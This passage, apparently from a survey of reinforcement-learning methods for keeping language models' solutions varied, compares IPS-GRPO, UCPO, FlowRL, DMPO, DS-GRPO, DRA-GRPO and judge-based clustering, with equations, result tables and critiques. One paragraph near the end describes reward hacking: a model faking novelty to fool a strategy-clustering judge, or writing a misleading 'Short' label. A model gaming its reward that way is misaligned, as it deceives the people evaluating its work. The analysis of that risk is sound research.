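ARM counts how often each format appears in a group and raises the reward of the rare ones. Developers can count answers in the same way when a question has several correct ones. For example, more than one causal graph may fit the results of an experiment, and a model that always proposes the same graph earns full reward but misses the others. For such tasks, Sinha and colleagues developed IPS-GRPO (inverse probability scaling), which divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. On three sets of puzzles, IPS-GRPO found three to six times as many of the correct answers as plain GRPO, but its results vary erratically with group size. Other methods for the same problem are designed to produce different final distributions, and some do not favour rare answers at all.

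### Why the shares settle in proportion to reward

IPS-GRPO changes one step of GRPO. Before computing advantages, it replaces each reward r with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\max(\hat p,\ \epsilon)}$$

where p̂ is the fraction of the group's responses with the same outcome. The floor ε keeps a very rare outcome from getting an extreme reward.

In the equation for small controlled models, an outcome's logit changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). Dividing each reward by its exact probability makes the average reward equal to the sum of all the rewards, R, so the logit changes at the rate

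$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - R\right) = r_i - p_i R$$

This is zero when p_i = r_i/R, so the probabilities stop changing when they are proportional to reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that exact updates always lead to this point. Wrong answers with a reward of 0 disappear, and answers with equal rewards end up equally common.

In the earlier example with three formats, dividing by frequency reverses the push on code, which was common but not the most accurate format:

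| Format | Share | Accuracy | Push, plain reward | Push, divided reward | Balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60% | 0.7 | +0.084 | −0.32 | 41% |
| Long chain of thought | 10% | 0.8 | +0.024 | +0.63 | 47% |
| Direct answer | 30% | 0.2 | −0.108 | −0.31 | 12% |

At the start of training, ARM's factor G/F is equivalent to IPS-GRPO's division of reward by frequency, with the format as the outcome and the format's accuracy as its average reward. This is why the formats' shares in ARM balance in proportion to their accuracy. ARM's factor fades during training, whereas IPS-GRPO's division does not.

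Dividing reward by frequency preserves variety only among the outcomes being counted. On the earlier grid with two end points, a policy trained with IPS-GRPO regularly reached both but still settled on a few paths to each. If the outcomes counted are formats, a model could likewise keep all of them but use only one strategy within each.

### Noise in small groups

The proof assumes exact probabilities, but IPS-GRPO estimates them from the counts in one group. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 10% and the group has eight responses. The answer is absent from 43% of groups, appears once in 38% and twice in 15%. Its reward is multiplied by 8 when it appears once and by 4 when it appears twice, while the exact probability would give a factor of 10. The standard deviation of the estimated frequency is about 0.11, which is larger than the probability, and it falls to about 0.04 in groups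 of 64.

Small groups also bias credit towards common answers. If an answer with reward 1 appears in a group, its scaled rewards add up to G, however many times it appears. An answer with a probability of 50% gets this credit in nearly every group of eight, but one with a probability of 2% gets it in only 15% of groups of eight and 73% of groups of 64. Dividing by each answer's exact probability would give both the same credit on average.

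### Recovering every valid hypothesis

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. It has three tasks:

- In causal inference, the model proposes a graph of cause and effect among four variables that fits the results of three interventions.
- In 3D reconstruction, it sees which cells of a 3 × 3 grid are occupied from above and proposes a stack of blocks up to three layers high. With three occupied cells, there are 3³, or 27, valid structures.
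- In the Boolean task, it proposes a logical expression in two variables that fits a partial table of inputs and outputs. Expressions that differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of terms, count as one.

They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and 0 otherwise. They compared IPS-GRPO with plain GRPO and with FlowRL (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to match its probabilities to a target distribution. The table shows the recovery rate, the percentage of valid answers that the trained model produced at least once in a fixed number of samples, averaged over five random seeds.

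| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The differences are large, and all three methods had the same rewards and number of samples. Each task had separate training and test problems, so the model learned to vary its answers even on problems it had not seen in training. But the recovery rate doesn't count wrong answers, so a model could raise it while making more mistakes. Because the comparison leaves out the untrained model, it also doesn't show whether IPS-GRPO preserved variety that the other methods destroyed or added variety that the model had lacked.

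### Group size and the floor

An ablation on the causal task varied the group size and the floor. The table shows recovery rates in per cent.

| Group size | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| 16 | 41.0 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| 32 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
| 64 | 36.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 |

The lowest frequency an outcome can have in a group is 1/G, so a floor has no effect unless it is higher than that. In groups of four, the lowest frequency is 0.25, and all three floors give the same result. In groups of eight, it is 0.125, so only the floor of 0.2 has any effect. A floor of 0.01 is below 1/G at every group size tested, so the first column shows the method without a floor.

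In that column, recovery rises from 17.6% to 41.0% as the group grows from 4 to 16, as expected if larger groups give better estimates. It then falls to 32.1% at 32 and partly rebounds at 64. Sinha and colleagues explain that in large groups a rare outcome can get a very large reward, which makes training unstable. If that caused the drop at 32, a higher floor should help there, but the floor of 0.2 gives the worst result for that group size. The reported variation between seeds is at most 1.7 points, too small to account for these swings. However, the seeds may have varied only part of the process, such as test-time sampling, in which case the true variation between training runs would be larger.

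They recommend moderately sized groups with a mild floor, but the best result came from the highest floor tested. A floor of 0.2 weakens the correction considerably. Every answer with a frequency below 20% gets the same fivefold increase in reward, so the division no longer favours the rarest answers. Once all responses are correct, any mix in which no answer exceeds 20% is balanced, even if only five answers remain. At this setting, the method mainly stops any one answer from taking more than about a fifth of the responses.

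The 43.9% in the main comparison is the best of these fifteen results, so it may be somewhat inflated. Even the worst setting scored slightly above plain GRPO's 16.0%.

### Designing molecules

Sinha and colleagues also trained a small model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, similarity to known drugs, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors, and whether a program could find a way to synthesise the molecule. The harder version of the task, ALL-AMIDE, allowed only two classes of reaction in the synthesis. The baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecule design. The table shows how many different molecules scored above a reward threshold, averaged over three seeds.

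| Task | Reward threshold | REINVENT | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route | 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Any synthesis route | 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

The limit was 10,000 reward evaluations in the first task and 5,000 in the second. In the first task, IPS-GRPO also found its first 100 molecules above 0.85 in fewer evaluations (1,178 compared with 2,934).

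This is weak evidence for dividing by frequency, because the comparison also replaces REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO and includes no run with plain GRPO. The division may have had very little effect. If every molecule in a group is different, all frequencies are 1/G, so every reward is multiplied by G, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor. The large number of different molecules found suggests that repeats within a group were uncommon.

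### UCPO: a uniform spread over correct responses

Lochab and colleagues start by arguing that the target distribution should be a policy that gives only correct responses, all with equal probability. One reason they give is robustness. If a change in conditions made any 3 of 10 correct answers unusable, a uniform policy would still have 70% of its probability on usable answers, while a collapsed policy could have none. They also claim that a sufficiently small entropy bonus makes the uniform policy exactly optimal, but this is only approximately true, because with an entropy bonus the optimal policy always leaves some probability on wrong answers.

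Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

$$\log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where Z is the total probability of correct responses, q the model's distribution among them and u the uniform distribution. The coefficient τ was 0.2 in the training configuration for the smallest model. In practice, UCPO multiplies GRPO's advantage for each of the n correct responses in a group by n × w_i, where

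$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi_i}{\sum_j 1/\pi_j}$$

and π_i is the probability the model assigns to that response. If three correct responses have probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, their advantages are multiplied by 0.89, 0.97 and 1.14. The weights add up to one, so the total advantage of the correct responses stays the same.

Unlike IPS-GRPO and ARM, UCPO never gives a correct response a negative advantage. But it has no effect when every response in the group is correct, because it only multiplies the advantages, which are then all zero. IPS-GRPO still moves such a group towards balance if some answers appear more often than others.

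The theory behind UCPO treats solutions that share a strategy as one outcome, but its formula measures rarity by the probability of each individual response. Two long responses can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. When they do, the least probable of six correct responses in a group gets nearly all of the rarity weight. Its advantage doubles, and the advantages of the other five fall to 0.8 times their usual value. Longer responses tend to be less probable, so the extra weight can go to a long response that uses a common strategy.

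The next table gives averages, in per cent, over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the best pass@64 among five other methods for preserving diversity.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
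| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO but lowered pass@1 by 2 points on the smallest model. Its pass@64 lead over the best alternative is below 1 point, and two of the five benchmarks have only thirty problems each. The case for UCPO is stronger when pass@1 is considered as well, because on the smallest model the closest competitor at pass@64 scored only 35.1% at pass@1.

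Correct solutions also became more varied. The average fraction of unique mathematical expressions rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO, whereas the entropy bonus had lowered it.

### Changing the reward to fit the KL penalty

With a KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps two correct answers in the ratio they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to find rewards that would make the answers equally likely. In each batch, they choose an anchor z, the response with the highest probability under the reference model among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

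$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels the reference probability of y, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. With β at 0.001, a response 1,000 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of only about 0.007. The paper reports that this method, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

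The bonus depends on the fixed reference model, so it does not shrink as the response becomes more common during training. The KL penalty has to counteract it, but without a KL penalty, β is zero and the bonus disappears. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also upset this balance by magnifying tiny differences in reward, as it does with brevity bonuses.

The threshold removes differences in quality among good responses. With a threshold of 0.7, responses with original rewards of 0.75 and 1 would become equally likely.

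Like UCPO, this method aims for a uniform distribution over individual responses, which is very different from giving each format an equal share. Like a bonus on the entropy of whole responses, it would favour long chains of thought over direct answers, because long chains have far more possible wordings.

### Matching a distribution: FlowRL and DMPO

FlowRL trains the model to match a target distribution that is proportional to

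$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(\beta \hat r)$$

where r̂ is the reward after GRPO's normalisation. Here β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β in the formula for the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues set it to 15. A small extra network estimates the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation in logarithms. They divide the log-probabilities by response length so that long responses don't produce enormous gradients.

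Apart from this length adjustment, FlowRL's target has the same form as the optimum with a KL penalty. FlowRL can therefore counteract the feedback loop that widens the gap in probability between two correct responses of equal length, but it doesn't raise the rarer response's probability relative to the other above the original ratio.

Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL achieved average gains of 10.0% over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks and produced more varied solutions. In later comparisons, FlowRL recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics average of 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO. These experiments used different starting models and settings, so FlowRL's advantage may depend on them.

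Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) defines a target distribution within each sampled group. Each response gets a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. An extra term in GRPO's loss penalises the squared difference between this share and the response's relative likelihood under the model. DMPO bases this likelihood on the average log-probability per token to avoid a bias against long responses.

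DMPO gives each sampled response its own target share, so if seven of eight equally good responses use the same strategy, that strategy gets seven eighths of the target. The method therefore evens out the model's preferences among sampled responses without favouring a rare strategy, although Li and colleagues describe it as covering every good solution in the group. The target leaves considerable weight on mistakes. With α at 1, in the middle of their recommended range, a response with reward 1 has only about 2.7 times the target share of one with reward 0.

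DMPO scored higher than GRPO on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The score was the quality of the solution relative to a conventional solver's, with 0 for invalid solutions. On problems in text, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On problems with images, they scored 43.1% and 38.4%. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, 2 points more than GRPO. These scores measure how good the solutions are, but not how many different solutions the model can produce. Training with the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO, so the gain seems to require both terms.

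The methods therefore have different targets, even though all of them are meant to prevent mode collapse:

| Method | What gets extra weight for rarity | Target |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO, and ARM at the start | Outcomes or formats with few responses in the group | Proportional to reward |
| UCPO | Correct responses that the current model finds improbable | Uniform over correct responses |
| Rescaling by GX-Chen and colleagues | Good responses that the reference model finds improbable | Uniform over responses above a threshold |
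| FlowRL | Nothing | Close to the reference model, shifted towards higher rewards |
| DMPO | Nothing | Within a group, rises exponentially with reward |

### Outcomes that cannot be counted

IPS-GRPO needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. HypoSpace has one because a program can compare graphs, structures and expressions exactly. Images and free text almost never repeat exactly, so every frequency would be 1/G and dividing by it would have no effect.

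Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of how crowded an outcome's neighbourhood is. An encoder turns each outcome into a point, and the reward is divided by

$$\rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where y_i is the point for outcome i and h sets the size of the neighbourhood. An identical outcome adds 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing. If outcomes were always either identical or far apart, ρ would equal the number of copies, and the method would be the same as IPS-GRPO without a floor.

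In a navigation task with four equally rewarding areas, GRPO sent every path to one area, while the density method sent between 23.6% and 25.8% of paths to each. The density method's average reward was lower, at 4.59 compared with 6.96, because GRPO stayed close to one reward peak while the density method also sampled lower-reward points around all four.

They also trained a language model to rewrite prompts for a fixed image generator. One version of the reward gave 1 to any image whose measured similarity to the original prompt was above 0.2, and 0 to the rest. With Qwen3-0.6B and prompts from the MS-COCO data set, the effective number of different images per prompt rose from 9.5 with GRPO to 20.1, while average similarity to the prompt fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Because the reward was the same for any similarity above 0.2, some of the extra variety probably came from following the prompt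 less closely. When the reward also depended on the degree of similarity and on visual appeal, variety rose less, from 8.8 to 13.0, and similarity stayed at 0.24.

The number of distinct images depends heavily on the neighbourhood size, h. The effective number was 10.0 with h at 10, 19.8 at 25 and 12.1 at 30. If h is very small, every outcome is treated as isolated, and if it is very large, all are treated as equally crowded. In both cases, rewards are scaled by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. The method also relies on the encoder to place similar outcomes close together, which is harder for proof strategies than for images.

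### When an equal or proportional spread is unwanted

A target proportional to reward can give most of the probability to mediocre outcomes if there are many of them. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the rewards add up to 11, so the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. A chemist who wants many candidates to test might accept this, but a user who wants one good answer would not.

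The target also changes if a constant is added to every reward, although this makes no difference to plain GRPO. Many training recipes give a small reward for correct layout, even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two correct answers and a hundred possible wrong ones, and every response earns an extra 0.1 for layout. Each correct answer then has a reward of 1.1 and each wrong one 0.1, so 82% of responses in the balanced distribution are wrong. The division should therefore apply only to the reward for correctness. Negative rewards, which the proof of convergence excludes, cause a similar problem because dividing them by frequency punishes rare mistakes more than common ones.

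Dividing the reward by the frequency of the final answer has no effect on an ordinary mathematics problem. All correct responses share one answer, so their rewards grow by the same factor, wrong responses stay at 0, and the advantages are the same as in plain GRPO. To preserve different solutions to such a problem, a developer has to count something else, such as the format or the method.

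## Proofs and mathematics: rewarding rare solutions that carry no label

In ARM, each response opens with a marker that names its format, and in HypoSpace a program can check whether two answers are the same. Proofs and worked solutions have no such label, and two long solutions almost never match word for word, so counting exact copies would make every solution look equally rare. Developers have instead estimated rarity from the model's own probabilities, from similarity to the rest of the group, or from another model's judgment of the strategy. F-GRPO does not estimate rarity and instead trains less on easy problems, where common solutions crowd out rare ones most. Most of these approaches beat GRPO at pass@k for large k, but few of the experiments checked whether the model solved problems in more ways.

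### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied formal theorem proving, in which a model writes a proof in the programming language Lean and a program checks every step. A user can sample hundreds of proofs and keep any that passes, so pass@k at large k matters in practice. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. Training raised pass@1 through pass@16, but with several hundred attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the starting model.

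To improve pass@k at large k, training has to reinforce proofs that the model rarely finds. Suppose training makes correct proofs 20% more likely. If the model already proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at almost 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

GRPO instead mainly reinforced proofs that were already probable. For each of 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the 32 samples by their probability under the starting model and checked whether training had made each correct one more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable correct proofs but almost never that of the least probable, a pattern they call rank bias.

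They attribute the bias to the optimiser, because GRPO's objective gives the same credit for a 20% increase in a rare proof's probability as for a 20% increase in a common one's. The feedback loop in small controlled models suggests that shared steps are a more specific cause. A typical proof shares many steps with the other valid proofs in its group, so their updates also raise its probability, while an unusual proof may gain little from any update but its own. A small network choosing among 128 actions showed the same rank bias, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Lean or to language models.

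### The unlikeliness reward

The remedy lowers the reward of a valid proof according to its rank:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and rank 1 is the most probable response in the group. With β_rank at 0.25 and 32 samples per group, a valid proof gets a reward of 0.76 if it is the most probable response and 1 if it is the least probable. An invalid proof gets 0 at any rank. Training skips groups in which all proofs are valid or all are invalid, so the differences in reward within a group never come from rarity alone.

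If about 28 or more of the 32 proofs are valid, the group's mean reward exceeds 0.76, and the most probable valid proof gets a negative advantage. Validity therefore doesn't determine the direction of every update, although He and colleagues write that it still does. As in ARM, the method can to some extent make a dominant solution less likely, as well as make rare ones more likely.

The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each run solved at least once in 32 attempts during a single pass through the data.

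| Run | KL coefficient | Update steps per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@k at large k and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. With two update steps, it reversed the rank bias, so training raised the probability of rare valid proofs more often than that of common ones. The higher KL coefficient does not explain these gains. In a control run that changed only that coefficient, pass@k no longer fell below the starting model's but did not rise much above it.

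With the unlikeliness reward, the number of distinct proofs per step fell at first and then recovered, while it kept falling in the other runs. He et al. suggest that the penalty on dominant proofs let rare ones return. However, this count does not measure how many of the proofs use different ideas.

They also trained a model on a larger set of 11,000 theorems. On the standard benchmark miniF2F, it proved 50.6% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 49.2% for the starting model and 51.2% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version. The whole recipe is therefore competitive, but without a plain GRPO run on the same theorems, it is hard to tell how much the unlikeliness reward contributed.

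### More update steps on each batch

The table also shows that plain GRPO with two update steps per batch did nearly as well as the unlikeliness reward with one. Clipping may explain this. The first step pushes common valid proofs towards the clipping limit, beyond which they stop contributing, so later steps act mainly on the rarer proofs still below it. The rank bias persisted in these runs, but the updates were strong enough overall to make rare proofs more likely too.

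Sampling and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each update step added about 70, so going from one step to three lengthened an iteration from 190 to 330 seconds. Training became unstable at four steps. He and colleagues therefore prefer the unlikeliness reward, which adds almost no computation.

Their proofs were short, nearly all under 512 tokens. They leave open whether either remedy works for models that reason at length before answering.

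### Differential Smoothing: separate rules for right and wrong answers

The unlikeliness reward treats all wrong answers alike. Gai and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also change the advantages of wrong answers, in the opposite direction. Their DS-GRPO starts from GRPO's advantage A and adds a term that depends on the response's probability π under the model that sampled it:

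$$A^{\text{DS}} = \begin{cases} A-\gamma_p \log \pi(y\mid x) & \text{if correct}\\ A+\gamma_n \log \pi(y\mid x) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the less likely an answer is, the larger its bonus if it is correct and the larger its extra penalty if it is wrong. On Countdown, γ_p was 0.03 and γ_n was 0.01.

The split is there because variety is useful only among correct answers, and an ordinary entropy bonus also spreads probability over mistakes. GRPO tends to spread probability evenly across wrong answers and concentrate it on a few correct ones, and DS-GRPO counters both tendencies. This is consistent with earlier experiments described in *CoRPO* (2025), in which penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity.

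Gai and colleagues support the rule for correct answers with a theorem about the optimum under a KL penalty. With a bonus of −γ log π_ref, the optimal probability of a correct response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

If γ is half of β, two correct responses whose probabilities start at a ratio of 15 to 1 end at about 4 to 1. If γ equals β, they become equally likely, as under the reward rescaling of GX-Chen and colleagues. An entropy bonus on all responses would spread the correct ones in the same way but also flatten the wrong ones. The proof shows that not flattening the wrong ones gives the same accuracy and the same spread of correct answers, while keeping the model at least as close to the reference. The theorem describes only the optimum, not the path a GRPO run takes.

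The formula for DS-GRPO also rewards length. A 300-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 gets a bonus of about 2.0 at the Countdown setting, and an answer half as long gets 1.0. GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of only 0.58 when six of eight answers are correct. Unless the code corrects for length, a wordy version of a common solution can get a larger bonus than a concise version of a rare one.

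Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64. The next table extends the earlier comparison of GRPO with its starting model and shows each method's lead in points.

| Attempts, k | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

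DS-GRPO still outperformed the starting model at 8,192 attempts, which is the best evidence that it preserved rare solutions. It scored slightly below GRPO at 64 and 128 attempts. Using either half of the rule alone gave lower scores than using both.

Gai and colleagues also report that their method achieves higher pass@k than the unlikeliness reward on MATH-500 and Countdown. They tried several settings for the unlikeliness reward, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not test theorem proving, the task He and colleagues designed it for.

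### DRA-GRPO: discounting similar responses

A response can be improbable because it is long or oddly worded, even if its method is common. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, compare the responses with each other instead. A small embedding model measures how similar they are, and the reward becomes

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} s(i,j)}$$

where s is the cosine similarity between two responses, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. If every pair had a similarity of either 1 or 0, the denominator would be the number of copies, and the method would divide reward by frequency as IPS-GRPO does. Density-aware reward scaling uses the same idea for images.

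Solutions to the same problem share its numbers and vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close even when their methods differ. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but seven use one method and the eighth uses another. The seven have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to the eighth. Each common solution then gets a reward of 0.141, and the rare one gets 0.169. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same as in ARM's first worked group. If all eight solutions used the same method, the division would magnify chance differences in wording just as strongly.

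Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 problems with six responses per problem. The similarity discount raised average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% with GRPO to 56.7%. Nearly all of that gain comes from solving two more of the thirty AIME problems and one more of the forty AMC problems. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and by response length, the discount raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%. It adds only about 6 seconds to an 84-second training step. The main results cover only single-attempt accuracy, so they do not show whether the discount preserved different methods.

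### A judge that groups solutions by strategy

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to show why surface measures can mislead. Two responses that use the quadratic formula may look different because one includes more intermediate steps. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different method, even if the written response looks similar.

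Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, gives all the responses in a group to a larger language model from the same family and asks it to group them by overall strategy. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the judge had 72 billion. Each advantage then shrinks with the size of the response's cluster, f:

$$A_i^{\text{unique}} = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

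The exponent α lies between 0, which gives plain GRPO, and 1. The cluster size includes wrong responses as well as correct ones.

Suppose we sample eight responses to the quadratic. Five reach the right roots with the formula, one reaches them by factoring, and two make a mistake using the formula. The table gives the advantages under four rules. For the unlikeliness reward, we assume that factoring is the least probable response, followed by the two wrong ones. For DRA-GRPO, we use the similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 from above, and for the judge, we set α to 1.

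| Response | GRPO | Unlikeliness | DRA-GRPO | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct (5) | +0.58 | +0.34 to +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| Factoring, correct (1) | +0.58 | +0.91 | +0.95 | +0.58 |
| Formula, wrong (2) | −1.73 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −0.25 |

The judge's clusters separate the two methods most sharply, giving factoring seven times the advantage of a correct use of the formula. The effect of the unlikeliness reward depends on how probable each response is assumed to be. A factored solution takes fewer tokens, so it could be the most probable single response even though the model seldom factors. Its advantage would then be only +0.36, the lowest of the six correct answers.

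With the judge's weight and α at 1, the advantages in a strategy's cluster add up to (a − r̄)/σ, where a is the strategy's accuracy. This total does not depend on the strategy's share, so two equally accurate strategies get the same total even if one is five times as common. The weight therefore removes most of the benefit of being common but gives little extra help for being rare, whereas ARM's factor moves shares towards a balance. Like UCPO, the judge's weight has no effect when all eight responses are correct.

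But counting wrong responses also penalizes failures of a rare strategy more than failures of the usual one. If the single factoring attempt had failed, it would get −1.29, while each failed use of the formula would get only −0.18. A model that is only beginning to learn a rare strategy will fail at it often, and the larger penalty would discourage those attempts.

### Results of the judge-based method

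Hu and colleagues trained separate models on mathematics, physics and medical diagnosis, with eight responses per question. They report AUC@K, the average of pass@k from k = 1 to K. The table gives AUC@256 for Qwen2.5-7B. HLE is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

| Model | AIME | HLE | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
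| GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Uniqueness-aware | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

GRPO lowered the average on three of the four tests, and the judge-based method avoided that loss. On HLE, the judge-based method only matched the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B, it also scored higher than two other methods meant to preserve exploration, though by as little as 0.004 on physics.

Token-level entropy fell steadily during GRPO training and stayed higher with the judge. The cluster weights may explain part of this difference for a reason largely unrelated to rare strategies. At α = 1, they shrink every advantage in a group to an eighth when all eight responses share one strategy, and leave the advantages unchanged when all eight differ. The method therefore shifts training away from problems with one usual solution and towards problems that the model already approaches in several ways.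 A run that changed only the weight of each problem would separate this effect from that of rewarding rare strategies.

The most direct evidence about solution methods comes from a human evaluation of 20 difficult AIME problems. Hu and colleagues collected three to five written solutions for most problems, merged those with the same core idea, and checked which of these methods appeared in the correct responses among 32 samples. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two.

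This evaluation counts ideas rather than wording, so it is more informative than pass@k. But it compares the trained model with the untrained one, not with a GRPO model, so it cannot show how much the clustering contributed. A more accurate model also produces more correct responses in 32 samples, so it has more chances to cover a method.

### When are two solutions different?

People can agree fairly well on whether two solutions use the same strategy if they have a definition. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) defines a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, regardless of wording or notation. Two annotators labelled 600 pairs of solutions as same or different, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automatic method based on embeddings matched human labels with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.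 Embeddings can therefore capture strategy reasonably well when researchers choose the clustering rules carefully and check them against human labels. DRA-GRPO skips this step and uses raw similarities.

The definition also determines how finely the judge distinguishes between solutions. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) instructs its judge to group two solutions if one sentence can explain why both work, and to separate them if they use different mathematical tools. The judge in *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) treats direct casework and complementary counting (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting) as different strategies. Hu and colleagues ask for separate groups only when the overall strategies are "completely distinct". A judge that separates only very different solutions might group factoring with the quadratic formula as algebra, which would remove the bonus for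 factoring.

Even with fixed instructions, a judge's answers vary. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested whether a language model grouped solutions the same way when it saw only some of them. The two groupings agreed on about 88% of pairs of solutions when the model read short summaries. They agreed less when it read full solutions, especially in large collections, probably because long texts contain details that distract from the main idea. Hu and colleagues' judge reads full reasoning traces, although only eight at a time. Consistency alone is also a weak test, because a judge that put every solution in one group would be perfectly consistent.

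If the judge in the worked group wrongly gave one of the five correct formula solutions its own cluster, that response's advantage would rise from +0.08 to +0.58, the same as the real alternative's. Random mistakes of this kind add noise, but systematic ones are more serious because the model could learn to produce whatever the judge mistakes for novelty. For example, it might announce an unusual method and then follow the usual one, much as some hybrid models learned to write a "Short" label before a long response. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong clusters can distort the signal, but they don't report how often this happened during training.

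### F-GRPO: training less on easy problems

*F-GRPO* (2026) avoids deciding which solutions differ. It starts from the chance that a group provides a training signal but contains no example of a rare correct solution. Let μ be the probability that a response is correct, τ the probability that it is one of the rare correct solutions, and N the group size. Then

$$P(\text{signal, but rare solution missed}) = (1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

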